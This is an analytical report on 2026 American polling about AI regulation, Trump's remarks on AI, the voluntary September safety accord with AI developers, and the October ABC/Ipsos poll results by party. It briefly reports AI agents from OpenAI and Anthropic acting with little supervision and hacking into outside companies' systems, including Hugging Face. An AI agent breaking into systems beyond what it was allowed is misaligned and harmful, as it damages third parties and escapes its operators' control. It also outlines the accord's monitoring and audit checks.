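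The institute also had voters choose between pairs of policies, and it included the argument against regulation. Voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%, according to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The margins are very large, but the sponsor wanted this result, and the choice of alternatives can make one policy look like the sensible middle. Still, the preference for compulsory rules is consistent with the Maryland result, which came from a program that takes no position on policy.

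The AI Policy Institute reported that 16% of its respondents would have barred states from regulating AI, half would have let states act until Congress passed federal rules, and 20% would have let states set their own rules indefinitely. Even if the sponsor's wording moved these figures by 10 or 20 points, a majority still would not have supported preempting state rules without a federal law to replace them.

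Americans for Responsible Innovation also campaigns on AI. In its May 2026 poll, 77% of Republican voters supported federal testing, but they had just answered a question about terrorists, criminals and hostile governments using advanced AI to cause serious harm. 83% were concerned about this, and the question may well have increased support for testing. Still, 47% of the Republicans strongly supported testing, and only 13% opposed it.

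### Wanting rules from a government they distrust

Many people who wanted more AI regulation did not expect the government to do it well. In Pew's February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. In the first Annenberg survey, which was under way at the same time, 65% said there was "too little" regulation. If both figures are right, at least 32% of adults wanted more regulation but had little or no confidence in the government to regulate effectively.

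Americans' confidence in the government to regulate AI depended partly on who was president. In 2024, under Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats lacked confidence, according to the Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). By February 2026, under Trump, the share had fallen to 61% among Republicans and risen to 74% among Democrats. These changes partly offset each other, so the national total rose only from 62% to 67%. Most people in each party lacked confidence even when their own party held the White House.

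CBS News found a wider party gap in a YouGov poll of 2,064 adults, taken from 13 to 15 May 2026. YouGov asked whether government policy would make sure that people used AI in appropriate ways. Forty-seven percent said it "probably will not" and 20% said it "certainly will not". Eighty percent of Democrats, 76% of independents and 47% of Republicans gave one of these two answers (CBS News, 2026).

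| Poll | Opinion | All | Dem. | Ind. | Rep. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program for Public Consultation, July–August 2025 | Favor compulsory testing of AI used for important decisions | 79% | 81% | 63% | 84% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 (regrouped) | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 77% | 61% | 53% |
| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 74% | 88% | 80% | 59% |
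| Fox News, May 2026 | Put the public interest before innovation | 80% | 83% | 82% | 77% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 68% | 80% | 61% | 58% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI effectively | 67% | 74% | – | 61% |
| CBS News, May 2026 | Government policy will not ensure appropriate use | 67% | 80% | 76% | 47% |

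Pew counted independents who leaned toward a party with that party.

The two answers may be one complaint, because a person who thinks the government has done too little has good reason to predict that its policy won't keep AI use appropriate. Leaving the matter to the companies was not clearly better, since 59% of respondents in the Pew survey had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

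The Maryland survey is the best evidence on how people weighed this distrust, because the same respondents judged both the objection and the proposal. The most convincing opposing argument was that testing would give federal bureaucrats "excessive power" to build their own biases into AI. Sixty-nine percent of adults found it convincing and 79% favored testing, so at least 48% did both. Among Republicans, the figures were 73% and 84%, so at least 57% did both.

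In a national survey of 2,509 adults in February 2026, 80% favored creating a federal agency to monitor AI and enforce regulation, including 79% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground 2026* (2026). When the program asked adults in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive House districts about the same idea between late May and late June, support ranged from 75% to 83%.

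Distrust of Trump's administration in particular is harder to measure from these polls. In December 2025, Tech Oversight, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, asked some 1,800 people how much they trusted the administration to regulate AI in a way that protects the public. Thirty-nine percent did not trust it at all, 16% did not trust it much, and 36% trusted it a great deal or a fair amount, according to *National Tracking Poll #2512120* (2026). Just before this, respondents had been asked who benefits most from a president's AI policies, and about half answered "Big Tech". Asking that first probably lowered the trust they reported.

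Americans did not agree on who should regulate AI. In the December Fox News poll, 28% of voters chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, while about 1 in 10 wanted no regulation. In Annenberg's spring survey, which offered a simpler choice, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead and 15% the states, but a third were not sure. In May, when Fox News let voters assign responsibility to more than one group, 54% gave a great deal of it to the industry and 51% to the federal government. Many voters who called federal action urgent therefore also expected companies to take much of the responsibility, a view compatible with voluntary commitments alongside binding rules.

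### AI as a voting issue

In May 2026, very few voters considered AI the most important issue. In *May 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), from Puck, a news outlet that covers politics and business, voters chose their top two issues from a list of 16. AI was put first by 2% and second by another 2%, while 33% put cost of living first and 19% put it second.

Puck's result differs from the 77% who called AI regulation urgent in a Fox News poll the same month because the two polls asked different questions. Fox News asked about AI by itself, so respondents could call it urgent without ranking it against other problems. Puck's respondents had to rank AI above concerns such as grocery bills to choose it. A politician who opposed AI regulation that spring therefore disagreed with most voters but probably risked few votes.

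Neither party had a clear advantage on the issue. In an April 2026 poll of 1,001 registered voters, 51% thought the Democrats would handle AI better and 46% the Republicans, a difference that Fox News (2026) reported was within the margin of error. Annenberg's spring survey asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost to Trump in 2024, would have regulated AI better. Forty-two percent said better, 33% worse and 24% about the same, the largest share to give that last answer on any of the survey's eight issues.

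Annenberg took this as a sign that AI was less polarized than other subjects, but people still mostly sided with their party on AI when a question named Trump and Harris. Seventy-three percent of Democrats but 8% of Republicans thought Harris would have done better. That 65-point gap was the smallest in the survey, but the gap on prescription drug prices was nearly the same, at 66 points.

AI may also have influenced voters through issues they ranked above it. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of adults who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70% in Quinnipiac's polls. In Puck's poll, 23% of voters chose jobs and the economy as one of their top two issues, and some of them may have been worried about AI.

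## The AI dispute of September and early October 2026

In the month before interviewing began on 9 October, much of the alarm about AI came from the companies that build it. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had gone rogue and hacked into other companies' systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to that month's Center for AI Safety newsletter, *AISN #81*. Several industry leaders, most prominently Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of the most advanced models.

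### Trump's "hoax" remarks

*More voters sour on Trump's defiant populism* (Zapler, 2026) reports that over the weekend of 12–13 September, AI executives "practically begged" the administration to help protect humanity from their own product. On Monday, 14 September, Trump called the warnings a "HOAX" and said "there is a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers."

That answer treated fear of advanced models and local opposition to data centers as one dispute. Trump had already been arguing with opponents of data centers. In late August he wrote that communities would have reason to refuse data centers only "if they want to end up being backwards and poor".

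On Saturday, 19 September, Trump returned to the subject on Truth Social, his social media site. He added "the decimation, or destruction, of AI" to a list of hoaxes he attributed to Democrats, alongside Russia and his two impeachments (Stan, 2026, *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails*). The claim of a Democratic hoax fits the events of September poorly, because many of the warnings came from executives whose own companies would have to follow any new rules.

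In the same post, Trump promised an "AI Force", modeled on the Space Force, and a new AI "czar" to fill a White House position that had been vacant since March. In another post that day, he asked followers to vote on a new name for artificial intelligence. The choices were Superior, Extreme and Supreme Intelligence.

### Republican dissent over data centers

Many Republicans also opposed data centers. Stan cited a New York Times/Siena survey in which 47% of Republican likely voters opposed building them to power AI, compared with 75% of Democrats. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said the data center companies had dug their own grave, which Stan called an unusually direct break with a president of his own party. Abbott objected to how the companies behaved in the places where they build, not to the safety of AI models. Although New York had paused permits for large projects,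 Trump claimed that the campaign against data centers had largely failed once communities saw the salaries and tax revenue.

On 29 September a reporter asked Trump whether his support for data centers could hurt Republicans in the midterms. Trump replied that technology companies would make "massive contributions to communities", such as money for local schools and steps to reduce energy costs, The Straits Times reported. He predicted that data centers would become "very popular" and suggested that companies would have to build overseas if the opposition continued.

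### "Globalist" control and the talks with China

Trump also rejected international control of AI. On 22 September, he said the United States would keep racing to become the undisputed world leader in AI, according to *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence* (Datoc, 2026).

That did not rule out a limited arrangement with another government. During Chinese President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington the same week, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling incidents involving AI. Trump played it down a few days later, saying, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Those who wanted a slowdown could instead treat the American lead as a reason for one, since the country that is ahead is best placed to wait.

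### The September accord

On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. The next day Sam Altman told CNBC that the company was "pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model".

Trump spent the same day promoting AI. At the launch of America.gov, a chatbot for government services, he said he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology and promised the government would not support calls for "guardrails", according to Rugaber and colleagues. He then had lunch with technology executives at the White House and took questions with them on the driveway for about half an hour. Late that evening, he posted a one-page document on Truth Social.

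The September accord has two names in the coverage. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, call it "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". AI researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than any person. Trump uses the term for AI in general, and on 29 September he ordered federal agencies to do the same.

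Trump signed the accord with Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI. Microsoft did not sign, though the White House had invited its leaders to the canceled signing in May.

The companies committed themselves to four layers of checks, which Singh (2026), in *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives*, set out in a report for Reuters:

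1. Internal controls to monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as its developers intend, both in training and in use. These cover areas such as hacking and biological and chemical threats.
2. An internal team to make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator to assess independently whether the control and monitoring systems work as intended.
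4. An independent committee of the company's board of directors to receive reports from the internal and external auditors and from the staff who run the controls.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. According to Rugaber and colleagues, the companies were already taking some of these measures in some form or had promised them before.

The board committee might have made a difference at OpenAI. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Such warnings are harder to ignore if safety staff report to directors as well as to executives. But the directors would still be judging their own company and could decide to accept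 the risk.

The outside audits were narrower than the word "independent" may have suggested. As Singh describes them, the auditor checks whether a company's controls work as the company itself intends. A company with weak but reliable controls could therefore pass. Singh, Rugaber and colleagues, Basu and Duball do not mention any level of danger at which a company would have to stop training a model or withhold it from the public.

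### Who would check the companies

American public companies have a similar system for their accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside audit firm and a board audit committee. But federal law requires the audit, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the firms that audit public companies. The September accord had no equivalent. It named no auditors and was not legally binding, as Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) pointed out the next day.

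Two people in the auditing business made the same point in November, too late to influence the October poll. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who would audit the AI auditors, and Fortune's headline called the gap a "giant loophole". Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by an auditor, warned that without rules, firms that do poor work could undercut those that do it properly. Both writers have a commercial interest, since stricter rules for auditors would favor established firms, and Desai's company sells AI assessments. But the problem they describe is plausible, because a company that can choose any auditor has a reason to choose a lenient one if no one sets a minimum standard.

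Trump also made some promises about oversight that day but gave little detail. He suggested that about ten people would join a committee to "watch over the whole enterprise", and said he would name someone to oversee the accord after consulting the industry. The Straits Times reported only that he was considering the committee. The table shows what the companies and Trump had promised by the end of 29 September and what they had left open.

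| Point | Promise | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Outside auditors | Each company works with one | Names, qualifications, minimum standards |
| Safety standards | The companies meet regularly to set them | Their content and any deadline |
| Audit reports | They go to a committee of the company's board | Whether the government or the public sees them |
| National oversight | A committee of about ten people and an official in charge | Members and powers |
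| Breaking the accord | Trump considers it "morally binding" | Any penalty |
| Future law | It "may make sense" to put the steps into law over time | When, and what would prompt it |

### If a company breaks the accord

A reporter asked Trump whether the accord was binding in any way. "I think it's morally binding, yeah," he replied, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Press Gaggle* (2026). When another reporter asked who should be held accountable if an AI agent commits a crime such as hacking, Trump first corrected the term: "It's not AI, it's SI."

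Duball reported that the White House announced no way of enforcing the commitments. Trump said that if people used the models for bad purposes, "we are going to nab them", and listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with such misuse. That promise does not cover a company that skips an audit or whose board ignores the results.

Trump's list left out the FTC, although its power over deceptive business practices might cover a company that publicly promised outside audits and never arranged them.

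Private lawsuits were another possibility. OpenAI already faced a class action over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Duball, the plaintiffs relied on California's computer fraud law and argued that the agents' autonomy did not excuse OpenAI. Anthropic told prospective investors that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Such claims can make companies more careful, but courts act only after someone is harmed, while the accord's audits are meant to find weaknesses beforehand.

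### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, five days before the poll's interviews began, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026) lists three other members: FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael and federal personnel chief Scott Kupor. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

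Other outlets described the leadership differently. Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) reported that Clayton and Ferguson would lead the group together, while The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reported that all four would lead it.

Trump assigned the force to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI. He said it would also protect Americans' interests and consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. The News International reported that he did not say what powers it would have or outline any specific actions or oversight.

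The Super Intelligence Force was more modest than its name implied. It was a task force of four officials who already had other jobs, whereas the Space Force is a branch of the military that Congress established by law. Without a new law, the task force's members had only the powers of their own agencies, and the FTC's were the most relevant. Ferguson's inclusion partly made up for Trump's failure to mention the FTC five days earlier.

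It was also unclear how the force related to the September accord. Trump had promised a committee of about ten people and an official to oversee the agreement, but the force had four members. The Associated Press mentioned the accord as background to the announcement but did not report that Clayton's group would receive the companies' audits or check their work.

### A first step or a substitute

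Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start", and Amodei, who also signed it, used nearly the same words. Amodei also said that AI had "very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion". The accord allowed for the companies' promises to become law.

There is a reasonable argument for starting with voluntary audits, because few people have experience auditing the most advanced AI models. Congress can later write the methods that work into law, and companies that already follow them will have less reason to object. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord was intended to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in ways that make models safer.

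*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also called the accord "in many ways a positive step" but noted that other questions about governing advanced AI remained unanswered. It described the accord as a path toward self-regulation. So not everyone who considered the accord a good first step wanted a federal law next.

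Critics saw the accord as a way to avoid regulation. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university as Narayanan, was skeptical of relying so heavily on self-policing and warned that hacking incidents would have greater consequences as models improved. Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only "robust legal liability, regulation" and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

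Basu said the accord made industry self-regulation Washington's response to a series of alarming safety failures. He noted that David Sacks treated the matter as largely settled, announcing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety thanks to Trump. Some of the companies' leaders also had financial ties to Trump's movement, including Brockman, who signed for OpenAI. He and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. The donation does not show that the accord was a favor, but it gives people who already distrusted the accord another reason to distrust it.

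The prospects for legislation also supported the critics' interpretation. Duball called the accord a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump still opposed and Congress was deadlocked on. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who attended the meeting, said that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI, and that consensus was "elusive". A flexible agreement has some advantages if legislation becomes outdated that quickly, but the same argument could justify postponing a law indefinitely.

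Outsiders had difficulty judging even the administration's voluntary reviews of advanced models. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent in September, asked the White House to publish its framework for these reviews. The signatories argued that Congress needed the framework to write safeguards into law, and that the public needed it to hold the government accountable for its part in the reviews.

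By 9 October, the case for seeing the accord as a first step rested mainly on the companies' promises and one sentence about possible future laws. Trump had offered a committee and an overseer, but on the day he signed the accord he promised not to support guardrails. Someone who followed the dispute closely could have told Ipsos either that the government was doing too little, because the accord was voluntary, or that it was doing about the right amount, because companies had finally agreed to outside audits.

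## What the October poll found about regulation and Trump's handling of AI

About two-thirds of adults in the October poll said the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI, and 22% said it was doing about the right amount. The remaining 11%, roughly, said "too much" or skipped the question. In the same poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI and 30% approved.

The two majorities were almost the same size but differed in their party makeup. Republicans were much more likely to want more regulation than to disapprove of Trump's handling of AI, while Democrats and independents were more likely to disapprove.

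| Answer | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Gap between the parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government does too little to regulate AI | 80% | 66% | 54% | 26 points |
| Disapprove of Trump's handling of AI | 92% | 75% | about 32% | about 60 points |

ABC News paraphrased both questions in its article, which WOND Radio (2026) also published. The article describes the two-thirds as people who say the government is "not doing enough to regulate the growth and development of AI technology". The question about Trump's handling of AI probably followed the poll series' usual wording. In April, ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) asked whether people approved or disapproved "of the way Trump is handling each of the following". AI was not among the eight issues listed, so the April poll has no earlier rating of Trump on AI. ABC also did not specify whether the two October questions went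 to all respondents or only half, which makes little difference to the national results but matters for the Republican ones.

### Republicans who back Trump and want more regulation

The 32% in the table is an estimate, because ABC did not give one figure for all Republicans. It reported separately on MAGA Republicans, who identify with Trump's "Make America Great Again" movement and make up about six in ten Republicans. Eighty percent of them approved of Trump's handling of AI, so at most 20% disapproved. Other Republicans split almost evenly, with 49% approving and 50% disapproving. Weighting the two groups by size gives:

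0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 50% = 12% + 20% = 32%

Among Republicans, 54% said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, 22 points more than the 32% who disapproved of Trump's handling of it. So at least 22% of Republicans wanted more regulation but did not disapprove of Trump on AI. That is at least four in ten of the Republicans who wanted more regulation.

The true share is probably higher than the minimum of 22%. If Republicans' views on regulation were unrelated to their views of Trump, 54% of the 68% who did not disapprove would have said "too little", or about 37% of all Republicans. The two are presumably related, since someone who wants stricter rules has a reason to be unhappy with Trump, so the best guess is between 22% and 37%.

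The minimum is approximate. "About six in ten" could mean anything from 55% to 65%, but that would change the minimum by only a point or two. Sampling error could change it more. In the worst case, if Ipsos asked each question of a different half of the sample, the margin of error on the difference between 54% and 32% would be about 7 points, which would still leave a minimum of about 15% of Republicans. No respondent would then have answered both questions, so Ipsos could not find the actual overlap in its data.

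At minimum, nearly a quarter of MAGA Republicans must also have wanted more regulation. Even if every other Republican had said "too little", they would have accounted for only 40 of the 54 points, so the other 14 must have come from MAGA Republicans.

Someone can consistently approve of Trump's handling of AI and want more regulation. A Trump supporter could blame Congress for failing to pass a law. Others may have considered the September accord a good start that needed to go further, or approved of Trump's approach to China and not thought about regulation when they rated him.

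### What the 67% contains

Ninety-two percent of Democrats disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but only 80% said there was "too little" regulation, so at least 12% of Democrats disapproved without wanting more regulation. The same was true of at least 9% of independents.

The size of these groups nationally depends on how many people belong to each party. In the March Reuters/Ipsos poll, roughly 29% of people interviewed were Democrats, 40% were independents or others, and 31% were Republicans. Applying those proportions to the October party results gives 66% for "too little" and 67% for disapproval of Trump. Both figures are very close to what ABC reported, so the party mix in October was probably similar.

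With that mix, at least 7% of all adults were Democrats and independents who disapproved of Trump but didn't say "too little." At least another 7% were Republicans who said "too little" but didn't disapprove of Trump. The two groups nearly cancel each other out, so both national results are about two-thirds. If Republicans had backed Trump's policy as strongly as they backed him, the share wanting more regulation would have been well below the share disapproving of him.

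So at least one in ten people who disapproved of Trump's handling of AI did not say the government was regulating it too little. The rest could have held both opinions, but that does not mean one caused the other. A Democrat who wants an AI law and disapproves of nearly everything Trump does would have disapproved of his handling of AI whether or not such a law existed.

Some people did disapprove of Trump's handling of AI because of his approach to regulation. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, complained to the Associated Press that the government was going to let AI companies "do whatever they want" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The AP article covered a separate poll, which also found 67% disapproval. Ipsos could have measured how common her reason was by asking people why they disapproved, but ABC reported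 no such question.

### How opinion of Trump enters the rating

Trump's rating on AI looks much like his ratings on other issues. In April, his approval on the eight issues ranged from 23% on the cost of living to 45% on the situation at the Mexican border. On average, 34% approved and 65% disapproved. In October, 30% approved of his handling of AI and 67% disapproved, slightly worse than the April average but well within the range. Those figures are close to his April ratings on Iran (33% and 66%).

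The comparison is imperfect because the polls were six months apart and Trump's overall disapproval rose to a record in October. If Ipsos had asked about the April issues again in October, his ratings on them would probably have been a few points lower. People could therefore have produced a result very near 67% by answering as they usually do about Trump, without any special feeling about AI.

The question's format may encourage this. If AI was one item in a list of issues, as in April's format, respondents rated Trump on several subjects in a row. Someone who has just disapproved of him on inflation and taxes is likely to disapprove again on a subject they know less about.

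Many people knew little about Trump's handling of AI, or at least had no settled view of it. *Trump and AI* (2026), a mid-September survey of 1,007 likely voters, included "not sure" as an answer. Forty-two percent of Republicans chose it for Trump's handling of AI policy, while almost none chose it for his job as president. On AI, 40% of Republicans approved of him and 18% disapproved. In the October poll, about 68% of Republicans approved and about 32% disapproved.

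The missing "not sure" option may not explain the whole difference, because the September survey also used volunteer web panels, covered likely voters, and took place two weeks before the September accord. But Republicans who have no opinion of Trump's AI policy and have to choose will probably answer based on their opinion of Trump, and most Republicans like him. That would explain why approval gained more from the unsure group than disapproval did.

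The split within the Republican Party is also consistent with general opinion of Trump mattering a great deal. Approval of his handling of AI was 31 points higher among MAGA Republicans than among other Republicans, and the two groups differ by definition in their attachment to Trump's movement. They may also have different views of AI itself. Fifty-three percent of MAGA Republicans supported building new data centers, the highest share of any group ABC reported, so some of their approval may have come from agreement on policy.

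Some evidence suggests that Trump's AI rating reflected more than party loyalty. When Ipsos asked which party people wanted to control the next Congress, 35% chose the Republicans, "to support Trump's agenda", and 59% chose the Democrats, "to act as a check on Trump". Approval of Trump on AI was 5 points lower than support for a Republican Congress, and disapproval was 8 points higher than support for a Democratic one, so at least 8% of adults disapproved of Trump on AI without wanting Democrats to control Congress. But some people who dislike both Trump and the Democrats would disapprove of him on any subject, so the 8% does not purely reflect views on AI.

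This problem affects the regulation question much less because, at least in ABC's description, the question does not mention Trump. Democrats and Republicans differ by 26 points on it, less than half the gap on the handling question. Party still affects the answers, since people know who runs the federal government. Republicans might have been more willing to say "too little" under a Democratic president, and Democrats less willing.

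### How firm the Republican majority is

The 54 percent majority among Republicans is narrow compared with the group's estimated margin of error, which is about 3.7 points in the full sample and 5.2 points in a half sample.

An April poll by AP-NORC (2026), a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organization at the University of Chicago, had a more cautious published margin of error of 4.3 points for Republicans, including independents who leaned toward the party. AP-NORC interviewed 2,596 adults, almost the same number as the October poll. Its sample probably included more Republicans than the October poll's, but its margin was wider because its weighting reduced precision by more.

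The table applies each margin to the 54%. The last column shows how often chance alone would produce 54% or more if Republicans were evenly split between "too little" and all other answers.

| Case | Republicans | Margin, in points | Range around 54% | Chance if evenly split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sample | about 760 | 3.7 | 50.3% to 57.7% | about 1 in 60 |
| AP-NORC's margin | 882 | 4.3 | 49.7% to 58.3% | about 1 in 30 |
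| Half sample | about 380 | 5.2 | 48.8% to 59.2% | about 1 in 15 |

If all respondents were asked the regulation question, the Republican majority barely meets the usual standard for statistical significance, and only with the smaller margin of error. If only half were asked, the poll cannot rule out an even split. ABC was right to report a majority, since 54% is the best single estimate, but this poll alone does not justify much confidence that the true share is above half.

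Other polls give better reasons for confidence. The two surveys in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) and Quinnipiac's in March had already put the Republican share between 53% and 59%. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out on the same day as ABC's results. It reported that 61% of Republicans wanted more regulation, compared with 74% of Democrats and 56% of independents.

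Navigator is a progressive polling project, and wanting "more regulation" is not quite the same as thinking the government does too little. Navigator also found more support for regulation among Republicans than among independents, the reverse of the October result, which shows how unstable these party figures can be. Still, all five results are above half, and chance alone is unlikely to have skewed them all in the same direction. A bias common to all the surveys could, for example if Republicans who distrust both government and pollsters rarely take part, and more interviews would not fix that.

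Even if the true figure were slightly below half, "too little" would probably still be the most common Republican answer, because the question offered three choices. The other 46% of Republicans chose "about the right amount" or "too much", or skipped the question. In Annenberg's spring survey, "about the right amount" trailed "too little" by 14 points among Republicans.

The even split among non-MAGA Republicans on the handling question is still less certain. There were probably about 300 of them in the full sample, or 150 in a half sample, so the margin of error was 6 to 8 points. A majority of non-MAGA Republicans nationally could easily have approved or disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. But the difference between them and MAGA Republicans is far too large to be due to chance.

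### Which party people trusted on AI

Ipsos asked half the sample which party they trusted to do a better job of handling AI. Despite the disapproval of Trump, only 26% chose the Democrats, while 19% chose the Republicans, 6% trusted both equally and 49% trusted neither. That was the highest share for "neither" on any of the 13 issues in the poll, followed by 41% on reducing corruption in government.

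At least 41% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI without trusting the Democrats more on the issue, since 67% disapproved and 26% trusted the Democrats more. Thirty percent approved of Trump's handling of AI, while 19% trusted the Republicans more on the issue. The two questions differ, however, because people could approve of Trump without comparing him with anyone.

In April the parties had been nearly level, with 19% choosing the Democrats, 18% the Republicans, 11% both and 51% neither. By October the Democrats had gained 7 points, more than twice the margin of error for that change, which is about 3.3 points. The share who trusted both parties equally had fallen by 5 points, and the share who trusted neither had barely changed.

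The Democrats improved against the Republicans on all 11 issues that Ipsos asked about in both April and October, and AI was tied for the smallest improvement. This suggests that the September dispute did not cause the change on AI. In the table, a minus sign means the Republicans were ahead.

| Issue | Democratic lead in April, in points | Democratic lead in October, in points | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
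| Inflation | 1 | 14 | +13 |
| The economy | −1 | 9 | +10 |
| Taxes | −3 | 7 | +10 |
| Crime | −14 | −5 | +9 |
| Iran | 2 | 11 | +9 |
| Cost of living | 5 | 14 | +9 |
| Reducing corruption | 0 | 9 | +9 |
| Immigration | −5 | 2 | +7 |
| Education | 8 | 14 | +6 |
| Health care | 17 | 23 | +6 |
| AI | 1 | 7 | +6 |

On the ten other issues, the Democrats' position improved by an average of nearly 9 points. The September dispute may have helped them on AI, but a general turn against the Republicans is enough to explain the change. Trust in the Republicans fell on every issue except AI, where it was already low and went from 18% to 19%.

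The more unusual result is that half of Americans trusted neither party to handle AI better than the other, even though two-thirds wanted the federal government to do more about it. Regulation was a popular thing for a candidate to promise, but many of the people who wanted it did not expect either party to deliver it.

### Worries that Republicans share

Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans all saw a high risk that AI would hack into secure computer systems, eliminate many jobs, or leave people unable to make their own decisions without it. The parties disagreed about economic inequality. Only a minority in each party saw a high risk of human extinction, though Democrats were much more likely to see one.

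| Opinion | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk of hacking secure systems | 73% | majority | majority | majority |
| High risk of eliminating many jobs | 65% | majority | majority | majority |
| High risk of people losing the ability to decide without AI | 62% | 68% | 63% | 55% |
| High risk of more economic inequality | 54% | 66% | 57% | 36% |
| High risk of human extinction | 33% | 40% | 34% | 24% |
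| AI is bad for society | 57% | 63% | 58% | 47% |
| Oppose a new data center in own community | 72% | 81% | 76% | 58% |

The "high risk" figures may combine two answers, "high" and "very high". International Business Times described the jobs result as the share who saw a "high or very high" risk, whereas ABC used only "high". The figures are therefore probably better for comparing one worry with another than for judging how alarmed people were.

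The administration's June order addressed hacking more directly than the other worries. Hacking by AI had also already happened, in the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. A Republican worried about hacking could approve of the June order and still think voluntary reviews were not enough.

The administration offered much less to people who worried about jobs or about depending on AI. Neither the June order nor the September accord required a company to consider whether its product would replace workers or weaken their judgment. ABC reported that 55% of Republicans worried about losing the ability to decide, the only worry for which it gave an exact figure for a Republican majority. This worry was also more common among adults under 50 (67%) than among adults overall.

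The parties differed by 30 points on inequality, more than on any other risk. ABC found similar majorities worried about it at every income level, so the gap follows politics rather than people's own finances. This makes sense because the parties disagreed about inequality long before AI. Most Republicans saw a high risk of job losses, but only 36% saw a high risk of greater inequality, even though job losses might be expected to increase it. Some may have expected AI to eliminate jobs at all levels of pay, and others may not consider greater inequality a danger.

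Among Republicans, 54% said there was "too little" regulation of AI, and 24% saw a high risk that AI would cause human extinction, the most extreme of the warnings that Trump had dismissed. At least 30% of Republicans therefore wanted more regulation without seeing a high risk of extinction, so that fear cannot explain the views of most Republicans who wanted more regulation. Similarly, at least 18% wanted more regulation without seeing a high risk of greater inequality. Concerns about hacking, jobs and AI making independent decisions are more plausible reasons, although the overlap between each concern and support for more regulation is unknown.

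Fifty-one percent of Republicans called AI good for society, and 57% called it good for them personally. At least 11% of Republicans must have thought AI was good for them and still said the government was regulating it too little. Among all adults, 50% said AI was good for them personally and 49% said it was bad. Strong opinions about AI's effect on society were mostly negative, with 17% calling it extremely bad and 2% extremely good.

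### The benefits Trump promised

The administration's main argument for light regulation was the race with China, but only 30% of adults saw a big chance that the growth of AI would lead to American dominance in the technology. Republicans were the most optimistic, at 41%. These results weaken the argument as a reason to accept fewer rules, although someone could doubt that dominance was likely and still think the country should try for it.

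Adults were also skeptical of AI's economic benefits. Thirteen percent saw a big chance that AI would create many new jobs, while 52% saw little or no chance. Even among Republicans, 17% saw a big chance and 42% saw little or none. Only 20% of adults saw a big chance that AI would make people more productive, while 38% saw little or no chance. The most widely expected benefit was that AI would make everyday tasks easier. Thirty-four percent saw a big chance of that, about the same share as saw a high risk of extinction.

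### Data centers

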